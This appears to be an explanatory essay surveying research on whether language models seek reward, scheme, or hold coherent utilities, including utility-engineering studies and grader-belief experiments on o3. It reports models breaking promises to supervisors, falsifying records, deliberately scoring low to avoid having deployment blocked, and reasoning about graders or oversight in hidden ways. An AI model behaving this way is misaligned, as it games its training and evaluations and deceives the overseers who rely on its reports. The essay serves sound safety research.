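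The three kinds of model would behave alike in training but could differ greatly afterward. A schemer would have reason to seek power in deployment, while a patchwork might just keep following its habits. Training does not necessarily favor the motive that developers intended. If disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward, a model that always obeys is at a disadvantage.

How well a motive fits the training doesn't alone determine whether it emerges. A single general motive may be simpler to represent and useful in more situations, but a narrow habit needs less reasoning. Some researchers think schemers are more likely because they could have many different final goals. Others reply that counting possible goals means little without knowing which ones neural networks tend to learn. Pretraining also leaves models with humanlike patterns that short or incomplete reinforcement learning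 may not displace. Mallen has since stressed that the theoretical model leaves out reflection, which could change a system's motives after training and might turn out to be the largest influence on them.

"Reward-seeking" itself covers several aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that wants a high reward for the whole training episode from one that cares only about the return on its current action, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

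$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With one reward at the end and no discounting, every action has the same return, so the two motives lead to the same behavior. They can lead to different behavior when rewards arrive at several points. A third model might seek influence in deployment and give up reward to get it.

Developers could try to tell these apart with what the essay calls an honest test. They truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current reward should accept if it believes the offer. A model that wants to be deployed should decline, since accepting might lead the developers to discard it. Rejecting every model that accepts would therefore remove the easily detected kind and leave the models that want to be deployed.

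### What many rewards and merging change

When a model is trained on many rewards, any single simple reward describes what training selected for less accurately. A model with a patchwork of drives, one for each of Olmo 3's four kinds of reward, could do well on all of them.

A model trained on many rewards may still have one general motive. If each prompt has its own reward, a model that works out what the current grader checks, and does that, can maximize every reward at once. It would also maximize any weighted sum of them with positive weights, so developers could not infer its aim from the weights. Variety may even favor this motive, because a model that infers the scoring rule can do well immediately on an unfamiliar kind of task, while a model with a patchwork of separate drives would need a new one. This advantage is small if developers use only a handful of grading methods.

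A general motive to score well is harder to act on when each response receives several rewards. The model would have to infer how the rewards combine, and their effective weights drift under GRPO. Roughly trying to satisfy whatever the grader seems to check might still earn more reward than any narrow drive.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate teacher models instead of to earn reward. If the teachers reason about graders, the student can learn to reproduce that reasoning too. It might then pursue the grader's approval or only write as if it did.

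A model that pursues whatever is being scored may also do well on release tests if it recognizes what they measure. It would then look better on every behavioral target without becoming more honest or careful where nobody is testing.

There is no general reason to expect that averaging models' weights would average their motives. Suppose a tendency to please graders needs two parts, one that recognizes what the grader wants, with strength *a*, and one that acts on it, with strength *b*. Let the tendency's overall strength be *ab*.

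| First model (*a*, *b*) | Second model (*a*, *b*) | Tendency in each | Tendency after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The two tendencies in the first row average 0.5, but the merged model's tendency is only half that. In the second row, merging creates a tendency that neither model had. In the third, both models learned the same tendency in the same weights, so averaging leaves it intact. So if every specialist learned to look for what its grader rewards, merging might preserve that habit while weakening the skills on which the specialists differ.

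The available evidence concerns behavior, which is only indirect evidence of motives. Even in behavior, Kim and colleagues' merge of two answering styles and Choudhary and colleagues' merges of two safety skills mostly resembled one of the original models instead of blending the two. A more direct experiment would merge models with known, different aims and then test which aim the merged model follows. Højmark and colleagues built suitable models for another purpose when they trained three versions of one open model to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership.

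### Whether models' choices fit one utility function

Another way to look for a unified aim is to offer a model many choices and see whether one ranking explains them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

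They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

This test can fail, even though some reward function fits any policy. The 1,000 fitted numbers have to predict choices across all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes, including choices left out of the fitting. The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin flip.

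Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple classifiers could predict the utilities from the networks' internal activity. This shows that the networks contain information about the utilities, but not that this information affects their choices.

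In its most disputed finding, *Utility Engineering* (2025) calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with a rating scale. GPT-4o again favored some countries when the scale had no neutral option, but it answered "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

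The ratios also depended on the wording of the questions. The original questions asked which of two pieces of news the model preferred, without making clear that choosing one group meant the other would die. When a reader reran part of the experiment with this stated explicitly, GPT-4o's ratio of American to Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different situations, and that letting models reason before answering also brings the ratios much closer to 1. These results don't undermine the finding that preferences are coherent within one format, but they are evidence against treating the ratios as fixed values that GPT-4o holds across settings.

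Format matters even for choices that take a single token. A language model turns its scores *u* for the available labels into probabilities with

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that this is exactly a standard economic model of choice, with the scores as utilities. Some set of utilities will therefore always fit the choices from a single menu of options, so the test is whether the utilities stay the same across menus. The models in that study were coherent about economic content but also responded to irrelevant features, such as an option's position.

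In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Judges who could not see the outcome compared pairs of entries.

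| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, compared with one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added plea for a strong effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could have done better work. So a ranking that predicts thousands of choices did not detectably affect effort. The experiment is less conclusive about whether consequences in general affect effort, because harmful outcomes did make the work worse. A model may also have learned to do a user's task equally well regardless of its own preferences, or it may not believe that the sponsor is real.

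Preferences seem to matter more when a model chooses its own next task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to begin the task they chose. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear and preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

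Wang and colleagues designed some questions to elicit the kind of text models write when free to write anything, and nearly all the models' favorite questions were of this kind. They call this a preference for "leisure" and argue that training objectives don't easily explain it. A simpler explanation is that a model picks the question whose answer it is already most likely to produce. Several models also strongly favored options shown in one position, a bias the analysis had to remove. Models agreed less in their preferences among professional tasks than among questions.

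Preferences of this sort, such as an aversion to sorting and an aversion to unwelcome truths, can each be stable without serving a common goal. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, looked for a tighter connection by recording a model's stated probabilities and its decisions, then fitting the penalties that would best justify those decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, that work found only moderate coherence.

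### Whether behavior follows the grader

The most direct evidence on reward-seeking comes from models that reason in writing before they act. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported for OpenAI on part of the reinforcement learning used to train o3, one of the company's reasoning models. This part trained capabilities and came before any safety training. During it, the model reasoned more often about grading or oversight that the task had not mentioned, even in tests where the total amount of reasoning barely changed. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

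A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes its actions. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. This conflict matters because a model that is only trying to help might otherwise assume that everyone shares the grader's preferences.

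In the main test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish a coding task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents describe | Early o3 checkpoint | Late o3 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | 24% | 9% |

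The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership on harmless matters of coding style. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents about authority.

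Højmark and colleagues checked the method on the three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. They also applied it to an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its tests. When that model chose between two ways of writing lists, its choices shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

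This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make behavior depend on beliefs about the grader, which Turner's argument gave no particular reason to expect. The evidence covers only certain tasks, mostly in coding, and the o3 checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that released models receive. An unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could also have favored the grader.

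The experiment cannot show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, since both would produce the same shift. Reading the model's reasoning may not help. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes long chains of reasoning in which the model guesses what the testers want it to think they want, and these chains support almost any interpretation.

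Some observers doubt that models pursue even the grader's approval. A participant in the online debate *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that Anthropic's Opus acts on an overpowering urge, because it is nearly impossible to get it to change behavior that fails to satisfy the user or even a naive judge. A model with a real goal should adapt, as the o3 checkpoints did when their beliefs changed. The two observations may therefore reflect different models or situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the task.

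Alignment training made o3 reason about oversight less often in one test and more often in another. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in the released version, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring low, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 improved in the first test because its motives were better or because it had stopped writing down its reasoning.

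Anthropic has found signs that its models can be aware of a grader without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, so the representation was contributing to that reward.

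In ordinary use, written reasoning of this kind is rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. Those figures exclude any reasoning the models didn't write down.
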